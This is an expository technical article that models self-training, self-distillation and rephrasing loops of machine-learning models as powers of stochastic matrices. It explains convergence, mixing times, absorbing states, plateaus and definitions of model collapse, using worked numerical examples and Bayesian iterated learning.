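# Repeated self-training and self-distillation as powers of a stochastic matrix: when the loop settles, when it degenerates, and where the linear model fails

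## What a self-training loop is and how a matrix can describe it

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data that it or an earlier version of it produced. A self-training loop repeats this step, so that each model in a series learns wholly or partly from the outputs of the model before it. One pass, in which the current model generates data and the next model trains on them, is called a round. Such loops arise by accident when developers collect training text from the web, which already contains the output of earlier models. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, run a loop deliberately to make a language model lose private information.

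The main long-run question is whether the series settles, and on what. Probability theory can answer this for Markov chains, which are sequences of random steps in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state. If the number of states is finite, a square table of probabilities, called the chain's stochastic matrix, fully describes one step, and its t-th power describes t steps. To apply this to self-training, we first have to choose what counts as a state. It can be a single output, a whole model or a training example, and the matrix means something different in each case.

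### Three kinds of loop

The best-known kind of self-training loop retrains a model on sampled outputs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with small language models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories at kindergarten reading level. That model generated a new collection of the same size, a freshly initialised model trained on the new collection and generated the next one, and so on. TinyStories was itself generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; in this literature, "real" data often means only the data that start the loop. Each round can change the distribution of stories in two ways. The collection is a finite sample, so it differs by chance from what the model would generate on average, and the new model fits the collection only approximately. The sampling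 temperature also affects the distribution. At temperature 1 the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, while at 0.3, the other setting in the experiment, it strongly favours the likely ones.

In self-distillation, each model passes predictions to the next instead of samples. An image classifier, for example, gives each picture a probability for every class, say 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. These probabilities are soft labels, whereas "cat" alone is a hard label. A new model of the same architecture trains on the same pictures using the old model's soft labels as targets, then produces soft labels for the next model. Only the labels in the training data change from round to round.

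A loop can also run without any training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked a fixed language model to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase its own output, repeating this 50 times with the same instruction and no memory of earlier turns. When Qwen2.5-7B started from "We begin with a prologue" and always picked the likeliest next word, its output alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence. This is not strictly self-training, because the model's parameters never change. It belongs here because each step's output is the only new input to the next, and because a fixed matrix describes it more directly than it describes any loop with training.

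### Replacing old data or keeping them

Retraining loops differ in what happens to old data. In a replacement loop, the developer discards all older data and trains each round only on data from the latest model. In an accumulation loop, the developer keeps the original data and adds each generated batch to it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) defines the two procedures under their usual names, Replace and Accumulate.

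In the TinyStories experiment, the error on held-out text rose each round under replacement, for every model size and both temperatures, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation also gives the model more training text each round, which alone might explain the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran replacement with a synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace. The error still rose, but more slowly.

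Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that replacement is a poor picture of practice, since the data on the internet is still there after a model is trained. They also discuss a middle case, accumulate-subsample, in which the pool grows but each model trains on only a sample of it. Accumulation is surely the better guide for predicting what happens to web-trained models, but the mathematics starts with replacement because it involves less history to track.

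### One round as a matrix product

Sort a model's outputs into a few types. With two types, say plain stories (A) and fanciful ones (B), a row vector p = (share of A, share of B) describes the model, and p(t) is that vector after t rounds. Suppose that each round leaves nine tenths of A's probability on A and moves one tenth to B, and that it moves three tenths of B's probability to A and leaves the rest. The stochastic matrix P collects these fractions:

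| | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| from B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

No entry of P is negative, and each row sums to one because all of a type's probability either stays with that type or moves to another. If the shares start equal, p(0) = (0.5, 0.5), then after one round A's share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and B's is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. This is the row vector times the matrix, p(1) = p(0)P. A second round gives p(2) = p(1)P = (0.66, 0.34). Since p(1) = p(0)P, this equals p(0)P², and in general p(t) = p(0)Pᵗ. As a check, P² has rows (0.84, 0.16) and (0.48, 0.52), which average to (0.66, 0.34).

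Geng and colleagues write their rephrasing loop in this form, with a row and a column for every possible sentence. They treat a round trip through another language, such as English to French and back, as the product of two matrices, one for each direction.

### Single outputs as states: the output chain

The two-type example is an output chain, meaning that its states are possible outputs and its matrix describes how one round moves probability between them. The formula p(0)Pᵗ assumes that P stays the same whatever the current distribution is. A single round cannot test this assumption, because a matrix whose rows all equal p(1) turns any starting distribution into p(1), so some stochastic matrix fits any one observed step. The description is substantive only if the same matrix works from every starting distribution and in every round.

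Frozen models meet this condition because what they do to a sentence does not depend on how common the sentence is. Retraining meets it in an idealised case. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model equals the distribution of its training data, so a model retrained only on its own output never changes. The loop's matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A steady drift like the one in the table must therefore come from a bias in generation or training that acts on each output separately.

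A rule that favours whatever is already common breaks the condition. Suppose each round squares the shares of A and B and rescales them to sum to one, as sampling at temperature 0.5 does. A mix of only A or only B stays the same, so the identity is the only matrix that could describe the rule. But the rule sends (0.6, 0.4) to (0.69, 0.31), while the identity would leave it unchanged. Neural networks can also break the condition, though less visibly, because what they learn about one output may depend on what else is in the training set.

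Sometimes the rule changes on a known schedule. When Geng and colleagues alternated between different prompts, each round had its own matrix, so the loop was described by a product of different matrices instead of a power of one matrix. They point out that a single matrix is enough if the state includes both the sentence and the prompt in use. The same method works for anything else the rule depends on.

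### Whole models as states: the model chain

If the rule depends on the current distribution, then the current distribution can be the state. In the model chain, each state is a whole model, or the dataset that determines it, and entry (i, j) of the matrix is the probability that model j follows model i. The loop only has to be memoryless, meaning that these probabilities depend on the present model, not on how the loop reached it. In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proves that the sequence of fitted distributions is a Markov chain with one unchanging rule when each round draws a fixed number of samples, from the latest model alone or partly from an unchanging outside source, and fits the next model to them.

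The row vector q(t) lists the probability of each possible model after t rounds, and K is the matrix. Then q(t+1) = q(t)K holds exactly, no matter how non-linear the step from one model to the next is. The squaring rule, for example, is deterministic, so each row of its K contains a single 1, in the column of the model that comes next.

When the states are whole datasets, the matrix K grows quickly with the number of outputs and types. Consider two types, A and B, datasets of only two outputs, and a model that copies the proportions in its data perfectly. Ignoring order, the possible datasets are AA, AB and BB. From AB, the next dataset is AA with probability 1/4, AB with probability 1/2 and BB with probability 1/4. AA and BB can only reproduce themselves, so they are absorbing states, and once the loop reaches either one, the missing type is lost for good. With 100 outputs and ten types,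 there are already about 4.3 trillion possible datasets, counted by their proportions. K for a language model is far too large to write down, but it is useful because we can still prove things about it.

In this small example, the output chain is the identity matrix, and it correctly gives the average share of A over many runs, which stays at one half. But every run eventually ends in AA or BB, and only the model chain shows this.

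### What the state has to remember

In an accumulation loop, the latest model is generally not enough to serve as the state, because the next model depends on the whole pool of data. Two pools of different sizes can produce the same latest model but different next models after the same new batch is added. The loop becomes memoryless once the state includes the dataset. In special cases, a summary of the dataset is enough. Under Hardt's assumption of unlimited data and a perfect fit, the current model matches the pool, so the model, the pool's size and the new data determine the next model. For Turgeman and Tirer's loop, which fits a Gaussian (bell curve) to the accumulated data, the running mean, the running covariance and the number of data points are enough. The number of points is needed because each new batch has less weight as the pool grows.

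Parameters can also carry memory. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in language models that train on synthetic text, compares two regimes. In one, every round restarts from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) trained on human text. In the other, every round continues from the last checkpoint, so the parameters still reflect synthetic data that the experimenters have discarded. In this second regime, the state has to include the parameters.

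Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, say that retrained image models form a Markov chain only if the state includes both the parameters and the generated images. Including both works, but it is unnecessary for their own retraining experiments. They train each model from scratch on only the previous model's images, so once those images are known, the older parameters give no further information about the next model.

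### Training examples as states: the label matrix

Self-distillation needs a different matrix. Let Y be a table of the dataset's soft labels, with a row for each of the n inputs and a column for each class. Suppose the new model's prediction for an input is a weighted average of the old labels of all inputs, with larger weights on similar ones. One round is then Y(t+1) = AY(t), where A is the n-by-n matrix of weights. If the weights are non-negative and each row sums to one, A is a stochastic matrix, and t rounds multiply the original labels by Aᵗ. The states of A are training inputs, and A multiplies from the left, so it blends the labels of similar inputs and moves no probability from one output to another. For example, if two pictures have cat labels of 1 and 0, and each new label is 0.8 times the picture's own old label plus 0.2 times the other's, the labels become 0.8 and 0.2 after one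 round and 0.68 and 0.32 after two.

Some fitting methods do not give such weights. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a linear loop from the literature that refits labels on fixed inputs by least squares and then adds noise. Least squares also multiplies the labels by a fixed matrix, but that matrix can have negative entries, so it need not be the matrix of a Markov chain. Without the noise, a second refit changes nothing.

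### The next-token matrix is something else

A language model generates text as a Markov chain, which is different from the chain that describes the self-training loop. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes the text-generation chain, whose states are all token sequences up to the longest that the model can read at once. Each step adds a token and, when the sequence is at full length, drops the oldest. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and powers of its 14-by-14 matrix give the probability of each state after a given number of tokens. The model's parameters stay fixed during these steps, and one round of the TinyStories loop contains hundreds of millions of them.

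An experiment in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) starts with 20,000 symbols generated by a known ten-state chain. A small network learns to predict the next symbol from the current one, generates 5,000 new symbols, and retrains on the enlarged pool. Because the network sees only one symbol at a time, the experimenters can read its ten-by-ten next-token matrix from its outputs in every round. Each round of training produces its own matrix, and the matrix of round t is not the t-th power of the first. For example, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the matrix would be the same in every round, although its powers may converge within a few steps.

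### Fixed points, degenerate distributions and model collapse

A fixed point is a distribution or a model that one more round leaves unchanged. For a stochastic matrix P, it is usually called a stationary distribution, a distribution p with p = pP. In the two-type example it is (0.75, 0.25), because A keeps 0.675 of its 0.75 and gains 0.075 from B. By the convergence theorem for such matrices, A's shares of 0.5, 0.6, 0.66 and so on converge to 0.75. A fixed point is not necessarily good. Under the identity matrix every distribution is a fixed point, including that of a perfect model and that of a model that produces only A.

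A distribution is degenerate if it is concentrated on one or a few outputs, or if it has lost all information from the original data. A loop can meet the second condition without the first. The example loop ends near (0.75, 0.25) from any start, so it retains no information about the original shares, but it still produces both types often. Borkar uses "degeneration" for something milder, a loop with fresh data in every round whose distributions are right on average but noisier than the source. He reserves "collapse" for the loop without fresh data, which ends on a single random output.

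Model collapse is, broadly, the progressive loss of quality or diversity over the rounds of a self-training loop, but researchers disagree on a more precise definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, collapse means that the error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without bound. Under others, it means that the distribution loses its variance, loses rare cases or whole clusters, or comes to include things that the real data never contained. One definition concerns how error shrinks as the dataset grows. In one image-generation study, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called that collapse because they counted any increase. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps getting worse, so they read the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

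Scholten and colleagues define collapse as the variance of the model's outputs going to zero. Turgeman and Tirer say a loop avoids collapse only if its estimates converge to the truth, so a loop whose error levels off above zero has collapsed by their definition but not by that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Definitions also differ on whether to judge a single run or the average of many. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single run, because training a large language model many times and averaging the results is too expensive. It defines collapse as the fitted parameters ending up at least some fixed distance from the true ones with probability approaching one.

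## What the powers of a stochastic matrix converge to, and how fast

In an output chain, the distribution after t rounds is p(0)Pᵗ, so its long-run behavior depends on the powers of P. For a large class of matrices, all the rows of Pᵗ approach the same row, so the loop converges to that distribution from any starting point.

The powers converge if the chain has finitely many states and is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that the chain can get from every state to every other in some number of rounds. Aperiodic means that the possible numbers of rounds between visits to a state have no common divisor above one. For example, a chain that can return to a state only after an even number of rounds is not aperiodic.

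By the convergence theorem, such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution π, and p(0)Pᵗ approaches π from every start at least as fast as some geometric sequence Caᵗ with a below 1. Distance here is usually measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each output. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common.

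### A three-state example

Sort stories into plain, mixed and fanciful, and suppose that one round moves probability only between neighbouring types:

| | to plain | to mixed | to fanciful |
|---|---|---|---|
| from plain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| from mixed | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| from fanciful | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The stationary distribution is π = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

Now start with a model that writes only plain stories. Its distribution (1, 0, 0) is the sum of π, 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) and 0.25 × (1, −2, 1). One round leaves π alone, multiplies (1, 0, −1) by 0.9 and multiplies (1, −2, 1) by 0.8. After t rounds we therefore have

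p(t) = π + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ × (1, 0, −1) + 0.25 × 0.8ᵗ × (1, −2, 1).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The part of the error with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks most slowly, halving about every 6.6 rounds.

### Proof by contraction

The theorem follows from comparing two loops that share a matrix P but start from different distributions, p and q. Let D be the total variation distance between p and q. The amounts by which p exceeds q add up to D, as do the amounts by which q exceeds p, so p − q = D(u − v), where u and v are probability distributions. After one round the difference is D(uP − vP). Both uP and vP are weighted averages of the rows of P, so the distance between them is at most δ(P), the largest distance between any two rows. The distance between the loops after one round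 is therefore at most δ(P) × D.

The number δ(P) is the contraction factor of the matrix, also called the Dobrushin coefficient. *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (2013) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use, which is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two rows. The overlap of two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries. (The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) uses the name Dobrushin coefficient for a quantity that is large when the rows are similar.) In the example, the plain and fanciful rows overlap only in the mixed column, where both have 0.1, and the other pairs overlap by 0.15. The contraction factor is therefore 0.9, and any two starts are at most 0.9ᵗ apart after t rounds.

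A contraction factor of 1 for a single round does not settle whether the powers converge. *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting* (2024), a paper on sequential decision problems, points out that sparse matrices typically have that value. If the example had five types in a row, the rows for the two end types would have no column where both are nonzero. After two rounds, though, probability from both ends would reach the middle type, so those two rows of P² would overlap.

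If P is irreducible and aperiodic, some power Pʳ has only positive entries, so all its rows overlap and δ(Pʳ) is below 1. Aperiodicity means that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor above 1. These times are also closed under addition, so they include every large enough whole number. Irreducibility gives a path from that state to any other, and because there are finitely many states, a single r works for every pair.

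Next we look at the distribution after every r rounds. The distribution after k blocks of r rounds and any later one in this sequence both result from applying k blocks to some starting distribution, so they are at most δ(Pʳ)ᵏ apart. The sequence therefore converges, and its limit π is the same for every start. Starting from p(0)P instead of p(0) multiplies each term of the sequence by P, so the limit is πP. Since the limit doesn't depend on the start, π = πP. A single round never increases the distance to π, so the rounds inside each block converge too.

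Levin and Peres prove the theorem differently in their standard textbook, *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*. They write Pʳ as a mixture in which, over each block of r steps, the chain draws its new state from π with some fixed probability and otherwise follows another stochastic matrix. Once it has drawn from π, it stays distributed as π, and the probability that it has never done so shrinks geometrically with the number of blocks.

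A similar splitting gives a quick bound on the contraction factor. If every row of P contains the same distribution ν with weight at least γ, any two rows overlap by at least γ. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) proves in a lemma that the contraction factor is then at most 1 − γ. A loop that draws a share α of every round's data from the real distribution satisfies this condition with γ = α.

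### Eigenvalues and mixing time

Contraction proves convergence, but eigenvalues give the exact long-run rate. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Oskar Perron proved for positive matrices in 1907 and Georg Frobenius extended in 1912, limits these eigenvalues. An irreducible stochastic matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue, with only one eigenvector up to scale. Scaled to sum to 1, that eigenvector is the stationary distribution, and all its entries are positive. No eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, and if the chain is also aperiodic, all the others are strictly smaller than 1 in absolute value.

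The other eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, usually called the second eigenvalue, determines how fast the powers converge. Levin and Peres note that the t-th root of the worst-case distance after t rounds tends to this eigenvalue's absolute value. The contraction factor is never smaller than the second eigenvalue, according to *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015), so it gives a safe but sometimes very pessimistic rate. In the three-state example both are 0.9.

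The mixing time is the smallest number of rounds t after which the distribution is within a chosen distance ε of π, whatever the start, and ε is usually 1/4. In the example, the worst start is all plain or all fanciful, and its distance from π after t rounds is 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.25 × 0.8ᵗ. This distance first falls below 1/4 after 9 rounds and below 0.01 after 38.

For chains that are too large to solve, Levin and Peres bound the mixing time using only two numbers. Their bounds apply to reversible chains, in which the stationary flow from i to j equals the flow from j to i for every pair of states. The chain in the example is reversible. Let R be 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the absolute value of the second eigenvalue, and let m be the smallest entry of π. The mixing time is then at least (R − 1) ln(1/(2ε)) and at most R × (½ ln(1/m) + ln(1/(2ε))), rounded up. With R = 10, m = 0.25 and ε = 1/4, the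 mixing time is between 7 and 14 rounds.

The smallest entry m matters a great deal when the states are whole texts. If the rarest text has stationary probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the term ½ ln(1/m) alone is about 115, so the upper bound exceeds 115 times R. Some chains do take many times R to converge. Levin and Peres analyse a chain on strings of n bits that replaces a randomly chosen bit with a fair coin flip in each round. For n = 1,000, the second eigenvalue is 0.999 and the slowest error halves every 693 rounds. But the total variation distance stays near 1 for a long time, then drops to near 0 around ½ n ln n, or about 3,450 rounds. A loop of this kind would seem not to be converging, and then converge rather suddenly.

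### Several closed classes and absorbing states

A set of states is a closed class if the chain can move between any two of them but can never leave the set. An irreducible chain has one closed class, containing every state. Levin and Peres prove that a finite chain has a single stationary distribution exactly when it has a single closed class.

The example has two closed classes if the plain row becomes (1, 0, 0) and the fanciful row becomes (0, 0, 1). Plain and fanciful are then absorbing states, and the mixed state still loses 5% of its probability to each of them in every round. The loop converges from every start, but the limit depends on the start. The initial plain and fanciful shares stay where they are, and each gains half of the initial mixed share. A start of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) leads to (0.5, 0, 0.5), and a start of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) leads to (0.75, 0, 0.25). Every distribution with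 no mixed stories is a fixed point.

In general, the chain ends in each closed class with a probability that depends on where it starts. The textbook example is a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and stops at zero or n dollars. Levin and Peres show that a gambler who starts with k dollars reaches n with probability k/n and makes k(n − k) bets on average before stopping. The identity matrix is the extreme case, where each state is its own closed class.

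With only one absorbing state, the limit does not depend on the start. If the plain row is changed to (1, 0, 0) and the other two rows stay the same, the chain is no longer irreducible. The contraction proof still works, because after two rounds every type has some probability of having become plain, so all rows of P² overlap. All the probability therefore ends up in the plain state. A mixed story takes 30 rounds on average to become plain, and a fanciful one takes 40. The second eigenvalue is 0.971, so the share outside the plain state eventually halves about every 23 rounds. If the chain starts from the old stationary distribution, 46% of the probability is on plain stories after 10 rounds and 96% after 100.

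### Cycles

Periodicity causes a different failure, in which the distribution never settles. Suppose that plain and fanciful stories always become mixed, and mixed stories become plain or fanciful with equal probability. The matrix F for this loop has rows (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and its stationary distribution is again (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). But an all-mixed start goes to (0.5, 0, 0.5), then back to (0, 1, 0), and keeps alternating. The eigenvalues of F are 1, 0 and −1, and the part of the error with eigenvalue −1 changes sign each round without shrinking. The rephrasing loop that alternated between two sentences about a prologue was also a cycle of length two.

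The average of the first T distributions still approaches a stationary distribution as T grows, and Levin and Peres prove this for every finite stochastic matrix, irreducible or not. For F, the average of (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) is already π. A developer who pools the outputs of many rounds would therefore see a stable mixture even though the model keeps changing from round to round.

Cycles are easily broken, because in an irreducible chain a single state with some chance of staying where it is makes the whole chain aperiodic. The original example is 0.9 times the identity matrix plus 0.1 times F, so it stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a step of F. This keeps F's stationary distribution and changes the eigenvalues from 1, 0 and −1 to 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Exact cycles should be rare when the generator samples at random, since it will usually have some chance of reproducing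 its input. They arise much more easily with deterministic generation.

### A unique limit can still be a bad one

If the plain row is instead (0.999, 0.001, 0), one plain story in a thousand becomes mixed. The chain is then irreducible and aperiodic again, so the theorem applies in full. In the limit, the flow from plain to mixed equals the flow back, so 0.001 times the plain share equals 0.05 times the mixed share. Plain stories are therefore 50 times as common as mixed ones, and fanciful stories are half as common as mixed ones.

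| Plain row | Limit (plain, mixed, fanciful) | Second eigenvalue | Half-life of the slowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.9 | 6.6 rounds |
| (0.999, 0.001, 0) | (0.971, 0.019, 0.010) | 0.970 | 22.6 rounds |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.971 | 23.3 rounds |

The second and third rows of the table describe almost the same loop. Irreducibility rules out a share of exactly zero for any state, but it sets no useful minimum. A mix with 97% plain stories would count as collapse under most definitions in the literature, yet it is compatible with the convergence theorem.

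A replacement loop can also lose accuracy. Real data enter it only through the start p(0), and contraction erases the influence of the start. If real stories split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first model reproduces this perfectly, the original matrix still takes the loop to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), at a total variation distance of 0.35 from the real distribution. Every replacement loop that satisfies the theorem loses the original data in this way, as the two-type loop did. A small second eigenvalue, which is useful in a sampling algorithm, is therefore harmful here unless π happens to be close to the real distribution.

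The contraction factor can make convergence look much slower than it is. With the plain row (0.999, 0.001, 0), the plain and fanciful rows overlap by only 0.001, so the contraction factor is 0.999. Used as the convergence rate, this factor would give a half-life of 693 rounds instead of 23. Computing the factor for higher powers of P removes most of the gap.

### Plateaus that look like convergence

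A half-life of 693 rounds is real if the fanciful row is sticky too. Let the rows be (0.999, 0.001, 0), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0, 0.001, 0.999). The limit is symmetric, about (0.495, 0.010, 0.495), and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.999 and 0.899. From a start of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the shares develop as follows:

| Round | Plain | Mixed | Fanciful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
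| 50 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The mixed stories disperse within about 50 rounds. After that the distribution hardly moves, with the plain share changing by one percentage point between rounds 50 and 100. Someone who stopped at round 100 would wrongly report a fixed point near (0.73, 0.01, 0.26). They would also wrongly conclude that the limit depends on the start, since another start would give a different plateau.

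In a nearly decomposable chain like this one, the states fall into groups, with frequent movement inside each group and rare movement between groups. If we set the probabilities of moving between groups to zero, the groups become separate closed classes, and the plateau is close to the limit of that simplified chain. The second eigenvalue is close to 1, and the rate of movement between groups determines how close.

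Levin and Peres turn this into a lower bound on the mixing time. If a group of states has at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least 1/(4p), where p is the probability that the chain, if it is in the group, leaves it in the next round. The plain state here has p = 0.001, so mixing takes at least 250 rounds, and it actually takes 693.

I expect many output chains to have this structure, because one round seldom changes a text's topic. Fifty rounds, the length of Geng and colleagues' rephrasing runs, are enough to reach a plateau in the example above but far too few to leave it. A flat curve over a few dozen rounds is evidence that the fast errors have died out, but only weak evidence about the slow ones. Running the loop from very different starts is a better test. If the results agree, the start no longer matters, and if they disagree, the loop has either several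 closed classes or a bottleneck it has not yet crossed.

### Small errors in the matrix

Nobody knows P exactly for a real loop, so it matters how far the limit moves if the matrix is slightly wrong. Let P′ be another stochastic matrix with stationary distribution π′, and suppose each row of P′ is within total variation distance ε of the corresponding row of P. Since π = πP and π′ = π′P′, the triangle inequality bounds the distance between π and π′ by the distance from πP to π′P plus the distance from π′P to π′P′. The first is at most δ(P) times the distance between π and π′, and the second is at most ε. Rearranging shows that π and π′ are at most ε/(1 − δ(P)) apart.

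In the original example, the multiplier 1/(1 − δ(P)) is 10. Changing the plain row from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.91, 0.09, 0) introduces an error of 0.01, so the limit can move by at most 0.1. It actually moves by 0.02.

*Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (Bengio, Thibodeau-Laufer and colleagues, 2013) uses a related bound for a learned Markov chain. Each step of the chain adds noise to an example and uses a trained network to reconstruct it, and the chain's stationary distribution serves as the generative model. A network trained on finite data learns a slightly wrong step, but the paper concludes that the stationary distribution does not change much if the learned transition probabilities are close to the correct ones. It cites a theorem adapted from Schweitzer (1968), which says that the limit shifts by at most a constant times the largest row error. The constant comes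 from the inverse of the matrix I − P + Π, where I is the identity and every row of Π is π.

This is less reassuring when the constant is large, and it is about 1,000 for the sticky matrix in the last table, compared with 12 for the original three-state matrix. If the sticky matrix's true exit probability from the fanciful state is 0.002 instead of 0.001, with everything else unchanged, the limit moves from (0.495, 0.010, 0.495) to (0.658, 0.013, 0.329), a distance of 0.17 for a row error of 0.001. The final balance between plain and fanciful stories therefore depends directly on a probability that would take thousands of sampled transitions to measure to within a factor of two. An eigenvalue close to 1 causes both this sensitivity and slow mixing.

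Bengio and colleagues also warn that mixing can become a serious problem as a trained model gets sharper, because the clusters in its distribution may be well separated. They advise adding enough noise for the chain to jump between clusters. A better fit to clustered data can therefore make the limit harder to reach and to predict.

### Matrices that change from round to round

If the developer changes the prompt, the temperature or the training recipe between rounds, the distribution after t rounds is p(0)P₁P₂…Pₜ, a product of different matrices. The contraction factor of this matrix product is at most the product of the individual matrices' contraction factors, an inequality that *Completely Uncoupled Algorithms for Network Utility Maximization* (2018) uses to bound a mixing time. If the product of the factors goes to zero as t grows, the distributions after t rounds from any two starts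 converge to each other. This is called weak ergodicity.

When the matrix changes between rounds, the distribution can stop depending on the starting point without converging to a fixed limit. For example, a loop could alternate between 200 rounds of the matrix with the plain row (0.999, 0.001, 0) and 200 rounds of its mirror image, in which fanciful stories are the ones that almost always stay the same type. By the end of the second stretch, any two starts give the same distribution to within 0.00001. But the plain share is about 97% after each stretch with the first matrix and about 1% after each stretch with the mirror image, and it keeps swinging for as long as the alternation continues.

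If the matrices Pₜ converge to a matrix P with contraction factor δ below 1 and stationary distribution π, then the distribution converges to π. Let εₜ be the largest row error in round t. By the argument used for the perturbation bound, the distance to π after the round is at most δ times the distance before it, plus εₜ. Since εₜ goes to zero, the distance does too.

The loop can also stop changing while its state still depends on where it started. If round t leaves the state unchanged with probability 1 − cₜ and otherwise takes a step of F, it multiplies the gap between an all-plain and an all-fanciful start by 1 − cₜ. When cₜ = 0.1/t², the product of these factors converges to about 0.84, so that fraction of the original gap never goes away. When cₜ = 0.1/t, the product goes to zero, but so slowly that 47% of the gap is left after 1,000 rounds. This distinction matters for accumulation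 loops, because each new batch has less weight than the one before.

The order of multiplication also matters. In self-distillation, the matrix multiplies the labels from the left, so each new label is a weighted average of old ones. The largest label for a class therefore never rises and the smallest never falls, so once the labels agree they stop moving, even if the weights keep changing. *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* relates this to results on consensus, in which a network of agents repeatedly averages its members' values. Distributions are multiplied from the right, so even after different starting distributions have converged to a common one, it can still move as the matrices change.

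The contraction argument assumes that two loops with different starting distributions apply the same sequence of matrices. If the matrix in each round depends on the current distribution, as it can when a neural network is fitted to the data, the two loops apply different matrices and the argument no longer applies.

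## Loops with an unchanging rule: Bayesian learners and frozen models

Two kinds of loop use the same matrix in every round, as the results on matrix powers require. In one, successive learners use the same inference rule, and each learns only from data produced by the previous learner. In the other, a language model with fixed parameters repeatedly processes its own output. The first kind is called iterated learning. Researchers who study language change developed its theory because people learn a language from speakers who learned it the same way.

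### Learners that sample from the posterior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners. The first learner hears a few utterances, which are its data, and settles on a hypothesis, meaning a guess at the speaker's language. It then produces new utterances from that hypothesis, and the second learner sees only these. All learners share a prior P(h), the probability of each hypothesis h before any data arrive, and know the likelihood P(d|h), the probability that hypothesis h produces dataset d. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d), where P(d) is the average of P(d|h) over the prior, and samples one hypothesis from it.

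Each hypothesis is a whole model, so this is a model chain. Entry (i, j) of its matrix is

K(i, j) = Σ P(d|i) × P(j|d), summed over all datasets d.

The first factor is the chance that hypothesis i produces d, and the second is the chance that a learner who sees d picks j. Neither factor depends on the round or on how probable hypothesis i currently is, so K never changes.

The stationary distribution of K is the prior. Suppose that a learner draws a hypothesis h from the prior and then produces data d from it. The pair (h, d) has probability P(h)P(d|h). The next learner sees only d and draws a new hypothesis from P(h|d), which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of h among all pairs with this d. Replacing the old hypothesis with the new one therefore leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, so the new hypothesis is also a draw from the prior. This procedure is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians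 use to draw from complicated joint distributions by redrawing one component at a time from its distribution given the others.

By the convergence theorem, the loop approaches the prior from every start if K is irreducible and aperiodic. K is always aperiodic here, because every hypothesis with positive prior probability has some chance of reproducing itself. It is also irreducible unless the hypotheses split into groups that have no possible data in common. The limit does not depend on how much data each learner sees. Griffiths and Kalish, who first presented the result in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005), explain it by noting that the original data affect the loop once, while the prior affects it in every round.

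"Converges to the prior" describes the probabilities over many runs. A single run keeps moving between hypotheses, and over time the share of rounds it spends on each one approaches that hypothesis's prior probability. The loop therefore loses information about the original data without necessarily losing diversity. When the hypotheses are word frequencies and each learner adopts its average estimate, the result resembles genetic drift with a constant mutation rate, as Blythe (2011) explains in *Neutral Evolution*.

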